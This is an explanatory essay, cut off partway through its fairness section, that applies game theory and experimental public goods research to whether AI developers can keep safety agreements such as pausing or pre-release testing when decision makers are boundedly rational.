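# Does Safety Cooperation Between AI Developers Survive Boundedly Rational Decision Makers?

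## What AI developers could agree on, and when an agreement is stable

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors, but a bad enough accident with one company's model would also hurt its rivals and many people who never used it. Cooperation on safety means that a developer gives up some speed or secrecy to lower such risks, expecting its rivals to do the same.

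Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is the usual tool for judging whether safety cooperation between AI developers can last. The standard version assumes that players maximise their own payoff without error and hold correct beliefs about one another. Real people depart from these assumptions in systematic ways, which economists call bounded rationality. An agreement that perfect reasoners would keep may collapse among people who make mistakes, misjudge what others will do or resent a rival's advantage. People also sometimes cooperate where the standard theory predicts that they won't.

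The most familiar safety measure developers could agree on is to test models before release and let outsiders test them too. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, specialists from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, examined it during a limited period of access, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from NIST, the US standards agency. Developers can also share findings about how systems fail. Nuclear operators have done this for decades. After the Three Mile Island accident, they created and funded a private body that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry, a precedent cited in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and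 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Pacing is a more demanding commitment, which means slowing the rate at which models gain capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and leaders of rival developers soon agreed. Admitting outside evaluators reduces a company's secrecy more than its speed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic has granted evaluators permanent access. Six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

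In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the costs of responsible development as extra testing and research, lucrative products that a careful company declines to build, and above all the loss of being first. They concede that this last cost may be small, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter a market they understand better. The pressure to cut corners would then be weak, but their analysis deliberately assumes that being first is worth a lot. Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which already make drug companies bear much of the cost of a failure. AI developers bear less of that cost. They can still compete on products and prices while holding to the same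 standard of care.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

A best reply is the choice that benefits a player most, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best reply, so nobody gains by changing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The definition doesn't determine which one the friends will end up in, and that uncertainty causes much of the trouble with AI agreements.

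Most of the argument about AI races concerns two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the textbook payoffs: −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector whose partner gets −3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In Clifton's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

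Clifton splits the incentive to defect into two parts. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and "fear" is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both. In the assurance game, greed is negative because a player does worse by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, so only fear remains. Overcoming greed requires changing the payoffs, through penalties or the prospect of future dealings, but good evidence that the rival will cooperate is enough when fear is the only incentive to defect.

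Analysts disagree about which game describes AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states which put survival first face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Developers' own remarks offer a little evidence. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so" (quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). This fits the assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a player who knows that the rival will pause still builds. Amodei's reply, "I would prefer that", is weaker evidence, since players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Neither reply should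 count for much, because remarks on a conference stage don't commit the speakers to anything.

### The two-developer example

Whether an agreement to pause is stable can depend on a single quantity, the probability r that a hastily built AI causes catastrophe. In a simple game, two developers each choose to pause or to build. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, it wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI causes catastrophe with probability r, in which case both developers get D = −9. Otherwise, the winner gets W = 1 and the loser gets L = −1.

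A developer that builds alone gets 1 with probability 1 − r and −9 with probability r, for an average payoff of 1 − 10r. Its paused rival gets −1 or −9 with the same probabilities, for an average of −1 − 8r. When both build, the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each averages −9r.

| One developer's payoff | Formula | r = 0.05 | r = 0.12 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
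| Builds alone | 1 − 10r | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Pauses alone | −1 − 8r | −1.4 | −1.96 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −9r | −0.45 | −1.08 | −1.8 |

If the rival pauses, pausing gives 0 and building gives 1 − 10r, so building is better only when r is below 0.10. If the rival builds, building beats pausing by (−9r) − (−1 − 8r) = 1 − r, which is positive for any r below 1. Below 0.10, then, building is the best reply whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.10, building is the best reply only to a rival that builds, which makes it an assurance game. For other payoffs, the switch comes where (1 − r)W equals r|D|, or r = W/(W + |D|). If catastrophe were eleven times as bad, at −99, the switch would come at r = 0.01.

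In the second comparison, where the rival builds, the chance of catastrophe is r whether or not the other developer builds too, so the catastrophe term drops out of its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody from racing. In the two-developer example, the cancellation holds only if the rival builds. If the rival pauses, the developer's own choice determines whether there is any risk, and the full 9 points count against building. The developer's decision therefore depends more on what it expects its rival to do than on how much it fears the catastrophe.

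How confident must it be? Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing yields (1 − p)(−1 − 8r) on average, and building yields p(1 − 10r) + (1 − p)(−9r). Pausing is better when

p(10r − 1) > (1 − p)(1 − r), which simplifies to p > (1 − r)/(9r).

The left side of the first inequality is what a developer saves by not building against a rival that pauses, and the right side is what it loses by pausing against a rival that builds. The ratio (1 − r)/(9r) is the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which a developer does better by cooperating too. At r = 0.20 it is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, so a developer should pause even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to build than not. At r = 0.12 it is 0.88/1.08, or 0.81. Both are assurance games, but the second requires much more confidence in the rival, and just above the switch, cooperation is almost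 as hard to sustain as in a prisoner's dilemma. Greater fear of losing also raises the threshold. If the loser got −3 instead of −1, the threshold at r = 0.20 would rise to 0.62, although the switch would stay at 0.10.

Both developers also have to believe that r is high enough. Suppose one estimates it at 0.05 and the other at 0.20. The optimist builds whatever the other does. The pessimist knows this and builds too, despite expecting a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, because its payoff is −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it doesn't. Estimates that far apart are easy to find. Roussel and colleagues use a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in their model, but note that median forecasts of human extinction are often near 5 per cent. With the payoffs above, 15 per cent gives an assurance game with a threshold of 0.63, and 5 per cent gives a prisoner's dilemma.

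### What the example leaves out

The numbers are illustrative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to argue against it, warns that only the order of such payoffs should carry weight. The order is enough to tell the two games apart, but a confidence threshold also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, so 0.44 and 0.81 are aids to reasoning rather than estimates.

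There are more than two AI developers, which makes a pause harder to sustain. If a developer has three rivals who decide independently, the payoffs stay the same, and every developer that builds has an equal chance of winning, then at r = 0.20 pausing is the better choice only when each rival is at least about 75 per cent likely to pause, up from 44 per cent with one rival. At r = 0.12, each rival must be about 93 per cent likely to pause.

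The example also assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous, and this simplification has the opposite effect. If every hasty AI instead carries its own independent chance r of catastrophe, even one that finishes second, two builders at r = 0.20 face a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe. Their average payoff is −3.24, which is worse than the −2.6 from pausing alone. Fear of the other developer is then no longer a reason to build, and pausing is the best reply whatever the other does. Under this assumption, the game is an assurance game only when r is between 0.10 and 0.11. The truth presumably lies between the two assumptions and depends on whether a winner could contain a rival's unsafe system, which game theory cannot determine.

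The two developers are also equals. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead the other and find four "strategic worlds". In one both states pause, in another both race, and a third is the assurance game. The fourth, which they call Subversion, arises only when the players are unequal. The frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

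The value of r is also not fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back. Treating the decision as a single choice between "pause" and "build" also leaves out the degrees of care in between and the months in which each side can watch the other and respond.

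*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, anywhere from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A single number, the effective hazard, measures the danger of racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unrestrained racing is not.

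In one worked case, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and one that races straight away earns 0.3448. This gap of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race, although pacing would be worthwhile if the rival paced too. This is the assurance game again, in a richer model. The high-hazard region has no counterpart in the two-developer example, where mutual building is always an equilibrium because a developer that pauses does nothing about the risk its rival creates. In the richer model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk for both firms, and with enough at stake it is worth slowing down alone, at least for a while. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities hidden until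 deployment.

### Five things that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues use a general version of the threshold calculation, in which a company cooperates if cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting, given its estimate of what the other will do. Each of the five quantities in this comparison gives a factor that favours cooperation. High trust is confidence that others will cooperate, which is p in the two-developer example. Shared upside is a high value for mutual cooperation. Low exposure means losing little by cooperating alone, and low advantage means gaining little by defecting against a cooperator. Shared downside is a bad result for everyone when everyone defects.

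OpenAI's summary of the work gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors has a low advantage from departing from the standard, since its plugs would fit nobody's devices. When the European Union required lead-free solder, manufacturers that complied had low exposure to those that didn't, because the violators couldn't sell there.

Apart from trust, the factors work by lowering the threshold that p has to exceed, some more than others. The table shows the effect of moving one payoff at a time by 0.4 in the helpful direction in the two-developer example.

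| Factor | Payoff that changes | Threshold at r = 0.12 (from 0.81) | Threshold at r = 0.20 (from 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both pause: up 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Low exposure | Pauses alone: up 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Low advantage | Builds alone: down 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Shared downside | Both build: down 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Near the switch, where a developer loses almost nothing by exploiting a cautious rival, the most helpful change is to make mutual restraint more rewarding or lone building less so. Further above the switch, protecting the developer that pauses alone helps more. A penalty of 0.4 on building, whatever the rival does, makes both lone and mutual building less rewarding. At r = 0.12, it lowers the threshold from 0.81 to 0.44. At r = 0.05, the same penalty would achieve nothing, because building alone would still yield 0.1.

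The factors also reinforce one another. Askell and colleagues argue that if a company shows more trust in its rival, the rival has reason to trust it more in return, and that distrust can build in the same way. They therefore recommend a degree of forgiveness, so that one misread action doesn't cause trust to collapse. The recommendation is sensible, and in making it they already assume that players can misread each other's actions.

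### When is an agreement stable?

Roussel and colleagues use "stable" in the usual sense of a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone. By that standard, mutual pausing is stable at both r = 0.12 and r = 0.20. But the standard assumes that each side knows what the other is doing and always picks its best reply. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis similarly assumes companies defect only on purpose and understand each other's actions perfectly. A more demanding definition suits real developers better, under which cooperation is stable if it continues when beliefs, choices or motives depart somewhat from the assumptions behind the mechanism that sustains it.

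Two rational firms can race to disaster merely because each suspects the other is irrational. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that would each stop if their rival stopped, but are unsure whether the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. The chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small only when trust is high.

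An agreement is worth testing against four departures from the standard assumptions, one of which is partial matching. People who respond to restraint with restraint may give back a little less than they received, or less than they expect from others, so an agreement that relies on reciprocity has to hold even when they do. In the two-developer example, a partial matcher is a rival that matches some pauses but not others. Whether the agreement holds depends on whether the rival matches often enough to stay above the threshold.

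Developers will also sometimes pick the worse option, by accident or because nobody thought through what the rival would do next. The threshold gives a rough estimate of how much error an agreement can tolerate. If two developers both intend to pause but each sometimes builds by mistake, the agreement survives mistakes up to about 19 per cent of the time at r = 0.12, and up to about 56 per cent at r = 0.20.

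Cooperation can fail because developers misjudge each other, even if neither makes a mistake in acting on its beliefs. The threshold applies to a developer's estimate of how likely its rival is to pause, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose two developers at r = 0.20 are each ready to pause if they put the other's chance of pausing above 0.44. If each puts it at 0.40, both build, which seems to confirm their estimates.

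The last test adds concern for fairness to the example's payoffs, which already include the harm from losing the race. People often mind inequality for its own sake, and a board that has held back may care a great deal that a less careful rival got ahead. Suppose that resentment at losing lowers the payoff of pausing alone by a further 0.5. At r = 0.20, the threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.57, so a developer that gives its rival a 50% chance of pausing would now build. If instead nobody resents losing, but discomfort at winning unfairly lowers the payoff of building alone by 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.35.

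## Conditional cooperation and why it declines

Much of the evidence on partial matching comes from a single game, which economists have run hundreds of times. In the linear public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common project that benefits everyone equally. In a widely used version, four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If gᵢ is what player i contributes, that player's payoff is

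πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, while the group receives 1.6 in total. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 tokens, and if everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything gets 44, and one who gives everything alone gets 8. Contributing nothing is the best reply to anything the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, in which each can cooperate partially. Developers can also cooperate partially on safety, since they can test a model for two weeks or two months.

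People contribute anyway, at least at first. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) pooled 237 such games with 17,940 participants. Players first contributed 49 per cent of their tokens on average, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Economists agree on this pattern but not on its cause, and the cause matters to anyone who wants to prevent the same decline among AI developers.

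### What a conditional cooperator does

A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more. By contrast, an altruist who cares about the group's total income has the same reason to give whether the others give 2 tokens or 18, because each token adds a net 0.6 to that total either way. Conditional cooperation also differs from tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move in a repeated game. A purely selfish player can use tit-for-tat to get the partner to cooperate in later rounds, but a conditional cooperator matches others even when there are no later rounds.

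*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured this tendency directly with a version of the "strategy method", in which people state in advance how they would respond to each possible situation. Forty-four students in Zurich played the four-player game once. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll selected one player whose contribution would come from the table, while the other three gave the amounts they had first chosen. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player's table had a 5 in the row for 6, the project received 23 tokens and paid each player 9.2.

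Any row could matter, so players had a reason to fill in the whole table carefully. Because they played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish player who understood the game would enter 0 in all 21 rows.

Thirteen of the 44 did exactly that. Half were conditional cooperators, whose tables rose with the contributions of others. Six had "hump-shaped" tables, which rose until the others gave about 10 tokens and then fell, and three fitted no common pattern. Only four people matched the others exactly. Only 11.9 per cent of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave, a pattern that Fischbacher and colleagues describe as a self-serving bias. They predicted that this bias would make contributions spiral downwards in repeated play.

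The mix of types has held up well in replications. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 of them, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. An agreement that needs unconditional cooperators would therefore rely on people who are very rare, at least in the laboratory.

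### How partial matching wears cooperation down

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) tested the predicted spiral on 140 students. Each participant filled in a contribution table and played ten ordinary rounds in groups of four, which were randomly reshuffled each round. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the rounds, and the order made no detectable difference. Before seeing each round's result, participants also estimated what the others would give and earned a small bonus for close estimates. The experiment therefore measured what each person was willing to give, what they expected others to give, and what they actually gave.

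In their tables, 55 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators, 23 per cent were free riders, 12 per cent were "triangle" (hump-shaped) contributors, and 10 per cent fitted no type. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Expectations fell too, and people nearly always gave less than they expected others to give.

This leaves two possible culprits. People might grow steadily more pessimistic about one another, or they might keep undercutting whatever they expect. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how expectations change from round to round:

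new belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × own last belief.

A player who expected others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 6 would next expect about 8.3. The two weights add up to 0.984, statistically indistinguishable from 1, so a new belief is roughly a weighted average of the old belief and the latest evidence. This process has little built-in pessimism, because if others give what a player expected, the player goes on expecting about the same.

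Simulations then separated the two causes. When simulated players contributed exactly what they believed others would, contributions stayed near the starting level of 8 tokens, even if beliefs followed the estimated equation. Contributions fell when the players used the tables that real participants had filled in. This decline closely followed the real one when beliefs were realistic, but was much faster when players expected the last round's average to repeat. Contributions therefore decline because players only partly match what they expect from others, and they decline more gradually because beliefs change slowly.

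The process is simple enough to work out by hand. Averaged over all 140 participants, the tables come to approximately

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

Suppose all four players follow this rule and expect the others to repeat their last contribution. If everyone starts at 8, each player next contributes 0.956 + 3.4, or about 4.4. Contributions then fall to 2.8 and 2.1, and approach 1.7 (0.956 divided by 0.575), the contribution that the rule leaves unchanged.

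Nobody in this imaginary group is a free rider, but the average rule includes the zeros that real free riders entered, so its contributions are lower than a typical conditional cooperator's. Dividing both numbers in the rule by 0.77, the share of participants who weren't free riders, removes those zeros. The table compares the results with two simpler rules.

| Rule that everyone follows | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
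|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average without free riders | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Nine-tenths of what others gave | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Exactly what others gave | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Removing the free riders slows the decline and leaves contributions somewhat higher, but most of the cooperation still disappears. Among players who give nine-tenths of what others give, contributions fall more slowly but end up lower, because nothing in their rule keeps contributions above zero. If players give a fixed amount a regardless of what others do, plus a fraction k (below 1) of what others give, contributions tend towards a/(1 − k). The starting level affects how long the decline takes but not the final level.

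### The case that players learn what pays

A rival explanation is that many players may contribute because they misjudge their own interest, then give less as they learn from their earnings that contributing loses money. Contributions could then decline even if no cooperators were disappointed by what others gave. Most experiments can't distinguish this explanation from partial matching, because players see what others gave and what they themselves earned at the same time.

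In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), 616 participants, mostly students, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, some groups saw only contributions, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Among players who saw only earnings, contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent of their tokens, or 3.6 percentage points a round. Among those who saw only contributions, they fell from 47 to 29 per cent, or 1.9 points a round. Showing earnings as well as contributions sped up the decline by 1.5 points a round. This is hard to explain if everyone understood the game, because anyone who understood the payoff formula could already have worked out their earnings from the contributions.

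Other parts of the experiment also point to confusion. Before playing with people, participants played one round with computers that chose at random, so contributing helped nobody. Yet 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their tokens. Afterwards, only a quarter knew that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round is the same whatever others give. When asked about their motives, 54 per cent chose making as much money as possible, and 28 per cent chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

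Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that information about others' contributions has a negligible effect, but their evidence for this is weaker. The decline was about 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw contributions than in groups that saw nothing. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the margin of error includes effects of up to 2.2 points. The experiment shows that players learn from their earnings, but it doesn't rule out that they also respond to each other's contributions.

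The larger collection of games supports the learning explanation from another direction. Players should learn faster when their own choices account for more of what they earn, because in a large group the contributions of others swamp the effect of their own. Burton-Chellew and West define a player's influence as the share of the possible range of payoffs that the player controls. With N players and a return of m per token, this is

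(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

In the standard four-player game, influence is 0.6/1.8, or a third, and with two players it would be 0.6. Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster where influence was greater. The same pattern appeared in a "black box" experiment, in which people put virtual coins into a box without knowing that they were playing with anyone. Contributions dropped from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds where influence was 43 per cent, but ended at just over half where it was 11 or 12 per cent. Because these people didn't know about the other players, they can't have been reacting to unfairness.

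Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games in which each token returned more than it cost, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. Players began by contributing only 66 per cent of their tokens. Confusion or spite might explain why they held back, but generosity and selfishness do not.

### Matchers who become defectors

The partial-matching explanation assumes that people's rules stay the same while their expectations change. Fischbacher and Gächter asked each participant to fill in a table only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's rule changed. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, asked for a new set of responses in every round. Their 134 participants played ten rounds of a two-player game with changing partners. One player transferred 0, 50 or 100 tokens, the other saw this and responded, and each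 transfer tripled in value.

In the first round, 67 per cent of players were conditional cooperators and about 22 per cent always gave nothing. In the last five rounds, 77 per cent of the initial defectors still favoured defection, but only 30 per cent of the initial exact matchers still favoured exact matching. Many people moved from conditional cooperation to unconditional defection, and almost nobody moved the other way. This shift is worse for cooperation than partial matching. In the hand calculation, players who match exactly can sustain any level of contributions forever, but here the exact matchers were the least likely to keep their initial strategy.

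Andreozzi and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the decline. Cooperators may stop reciprocating when they discover that others would exploit them. Selfish players may learn that returning a stranger's favour earns them nothing. Or some players may cooperate early on because they could meet the same people again, then stop as the end approaches. If discovering exploiters were the main reason, showing players how their partners would have responded should have sped up the decline. About half the participants saw this information and it made no detectable difference, so learning by selfish players looks more likely. People who expected others to reciprocate were more likely to do so themselves, but the shift towards defection remained after allowing for these beliefs.

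### How much of the matching is real?

To test whether confusion explains cooperation, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told 45 of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. Conditional cooperators made up 67 per cent of the informed group and 60 per cent of the rest. Over ten rounds, the informed players gave an average of 7.5 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.1 for the others. The difference in contributions wasn't significant, but without statistical adjustments the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 tokens or more. The result is good evidence that people who know the selfish strategy often cooperate anyway, but it can't rule out a moderate role for confusion.

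In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let participants play only after they had answered a quiz correctly. People contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, which suggests that they cared about the humans. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) notes that in one of the two experiments, 74 per cent of those who had passed the quiz still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that participants gave substantial amounts to the computers too, and that no comparison group received the usual, briefer instructions. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters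 should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, which is sensible advice for future experiments but doesn't establish how much confusion there was in past ones.

*What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2022) is the most useful attempt to quantify the reasons people match others' contributions. Participants filled in several contribution tables, which removed possible reasons for matching one at a time. In one table, they responded to what their groupmates had chosen. In others, they responded to the choices of people outside the group, or to contributions that a computer had drawn at random for their groupmates. In the last, they responded to random numbers that affected nobody's payoff, and many still gave more when the number was higher.

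Measured by the slope of the average table, about two-thirds of the matching came from confusion or from "anchoring", the tendency to drift towards any number one has just seen. In a follow-up with separate groups, the share was 59 per cent, or 45 per cent among people who clearly understood the instructions. Most of the rest came from a dislike of unequal payoffs, a little from conformity, and almost none from returning kindness for kindness.

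Roughly half of the conditional cooperation in these experiments probably comes from confusion rather than a social motive, and both explanations for the decline are likely to be partly right. Cooperation that comes from confusion is the kind most likely to disappear with experience, so it gives designers of an agreement between developers little reason to expect cooperation to last.

### What happens to developers that match most of a rival's effort?

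Suppose two developers each begin with 100 days of safety testing per release, and each then does 90 per cent of what its rival did last time. After seven releases, each does 48 days. If each instead does 95 per cent of what its rival did, testing falls below half its starting level after 14 releases. Neither developer breaks with the other or decides to race, and each can honestly describe its policy as following the industry's practice. The same decline occurs if both mean to match their rival exactly but notice only 90 per cent of what the rival does.

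A small amount of unconditional testing changes the outcome considerably. If each developer adds 5 days regardless of what its rival does, the decline stops at 50 days, because 5/(1 − 0.9) is 50. Each unconditional day raises long-run testing by ten days when the matching rate is 0.9, but by only 1.7 days when it is 0.425, the rate in the students' average table. Unilateral commitments therefore add the most testing among developers that already match each other closely.

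The learning explanation makes a different prediction because it ties the decline to what players learn from experience. AI has only a few leading developers, and players learn fastest from their own payoffs in small groups. More information does not necessarily help. *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) found that people in a competitive setting became less cooperative in the long run when they could see information about their own payoffs.

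What developers would learn depends on the game they are in. A public goods player always loses by contributing. In the two-developer example, this is true only when r, the chance that a hasty AI causes catastrophe, is below 0.10. Above that, a developer does best to pause if it is confident enough that its rival will, so a good learner should discover that cooperation pays. But catastrophes are rare enough that a developer learning from its own results could easily learn the opposite. At r = 0.12, building alone loses 0.2 on average but succeeds 88 per cent of the time. A developer that built alone five times in a row would have a 53 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe, in which case it would probably conclude that its rivals' caution was a waste of money.

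Partial matching can also turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. Suppose a rival is certain to pause at first, and the probability then falls by a tenth of its current value each round. At r = 0.12, it drops to 0.73 within three rounds, below the confidence threshold of 0.81. At r = 0.20, it takes eight rounds to fall below the threshold of 0.44. Once the probability is below the threshold, even a developer willing to match its rival exactly does better to build. Above the threshold, however, a developer that pauses less often than its rival lowers its own expected payoff. An assurance game is in this respect more forgiving of imperfect players than a public goods game, because it gives them a reason to correct themselves that public goods players never have.

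### What could stop the slide

One possible remedy is to start again. Andreoni's experiments in the 1980s showed that cooperation resumed after a restart, which Fischbacher and Gächter take as evidence against pure learning, since players who had learned to free ride shouldn't forget it. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* instead attributes the revival to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Either way, a restart doesn't change the rule people follow. If the average players were reset to 8 tokens every four rounds, they would contribute about 4.3 on average instead of falling to 1.7, but their contributions would decline again after each reset. New summits and pledges might revive cooperation between developers in the same way, but they would need to be frequent.

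Sorting people by type seems to work better. Andreozzi and colleagues report that when experimenters group cooperative players together, cooperation commonly stays high throughout. Burton-Chellew and West caution that such grouping also changes which choices are profitable, so stable contributions in these groups may not reflect better motives. For a safety agreement, stability matters more than motive. The greater difficulty is that developers can't choose their rivals. A club of careful developers could admit only members with a good record, but it would still face competition from outsiders. Close matching in the early rounds is also a poor guide to later conduct if exact matchers are as changeable as they were in the laboratory.

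Larger rewards for cooperation may not be enough by themselves. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that raising the return on contributions did not significantly increase cooperation in one-time public goods games. This result is less discouraging for developers because a reward for mutual restraint can turn the two-developer example from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. By contrast, a higher return in a public goods game leaves free riding as the best reply as long as contributors get back less than one token for each token they give.

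A compulsory minimum addresses the slide most directly. If the average players had to give at least 5 tokens, their contributions would fall from 8 to 5 and stay there. They wouldn't go higher, because these players would choose to give only 3.1 when others give 5. Since everyone settles at the minimum, it has to be adequate without any voluntary effort on top. It also needs enforcement, either by an outside authority or by other members through costly punishment. Without enforcement, developers could comply somewhat less than others do, just as they do with voluntary contributions.

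## Fairness as a motive alongside payoff

Katuščák and Miklánek found that most of the matching they couldn't put down to confusion or anchoring came from a dislike of unequal payoffs. Economists call this motive inequity aversion: people will give up some payoff to avoid having less than others, or more. The standard mathematical version comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. If a player's own payoff is xᵢ and the other player's is xⱼ, the value that the player places on the result is

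Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Alpha (α) measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and beta (β) how much they mind having more. Suppose one player gets $6 and the other gets $10. With an α of 0.5, the poorer player values the result at 6 − 0.5 × 4, or $4. With a β of 0.4, the richer one values it at 10 − 0.4 × 4, or $8.40. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to be less far ahead.

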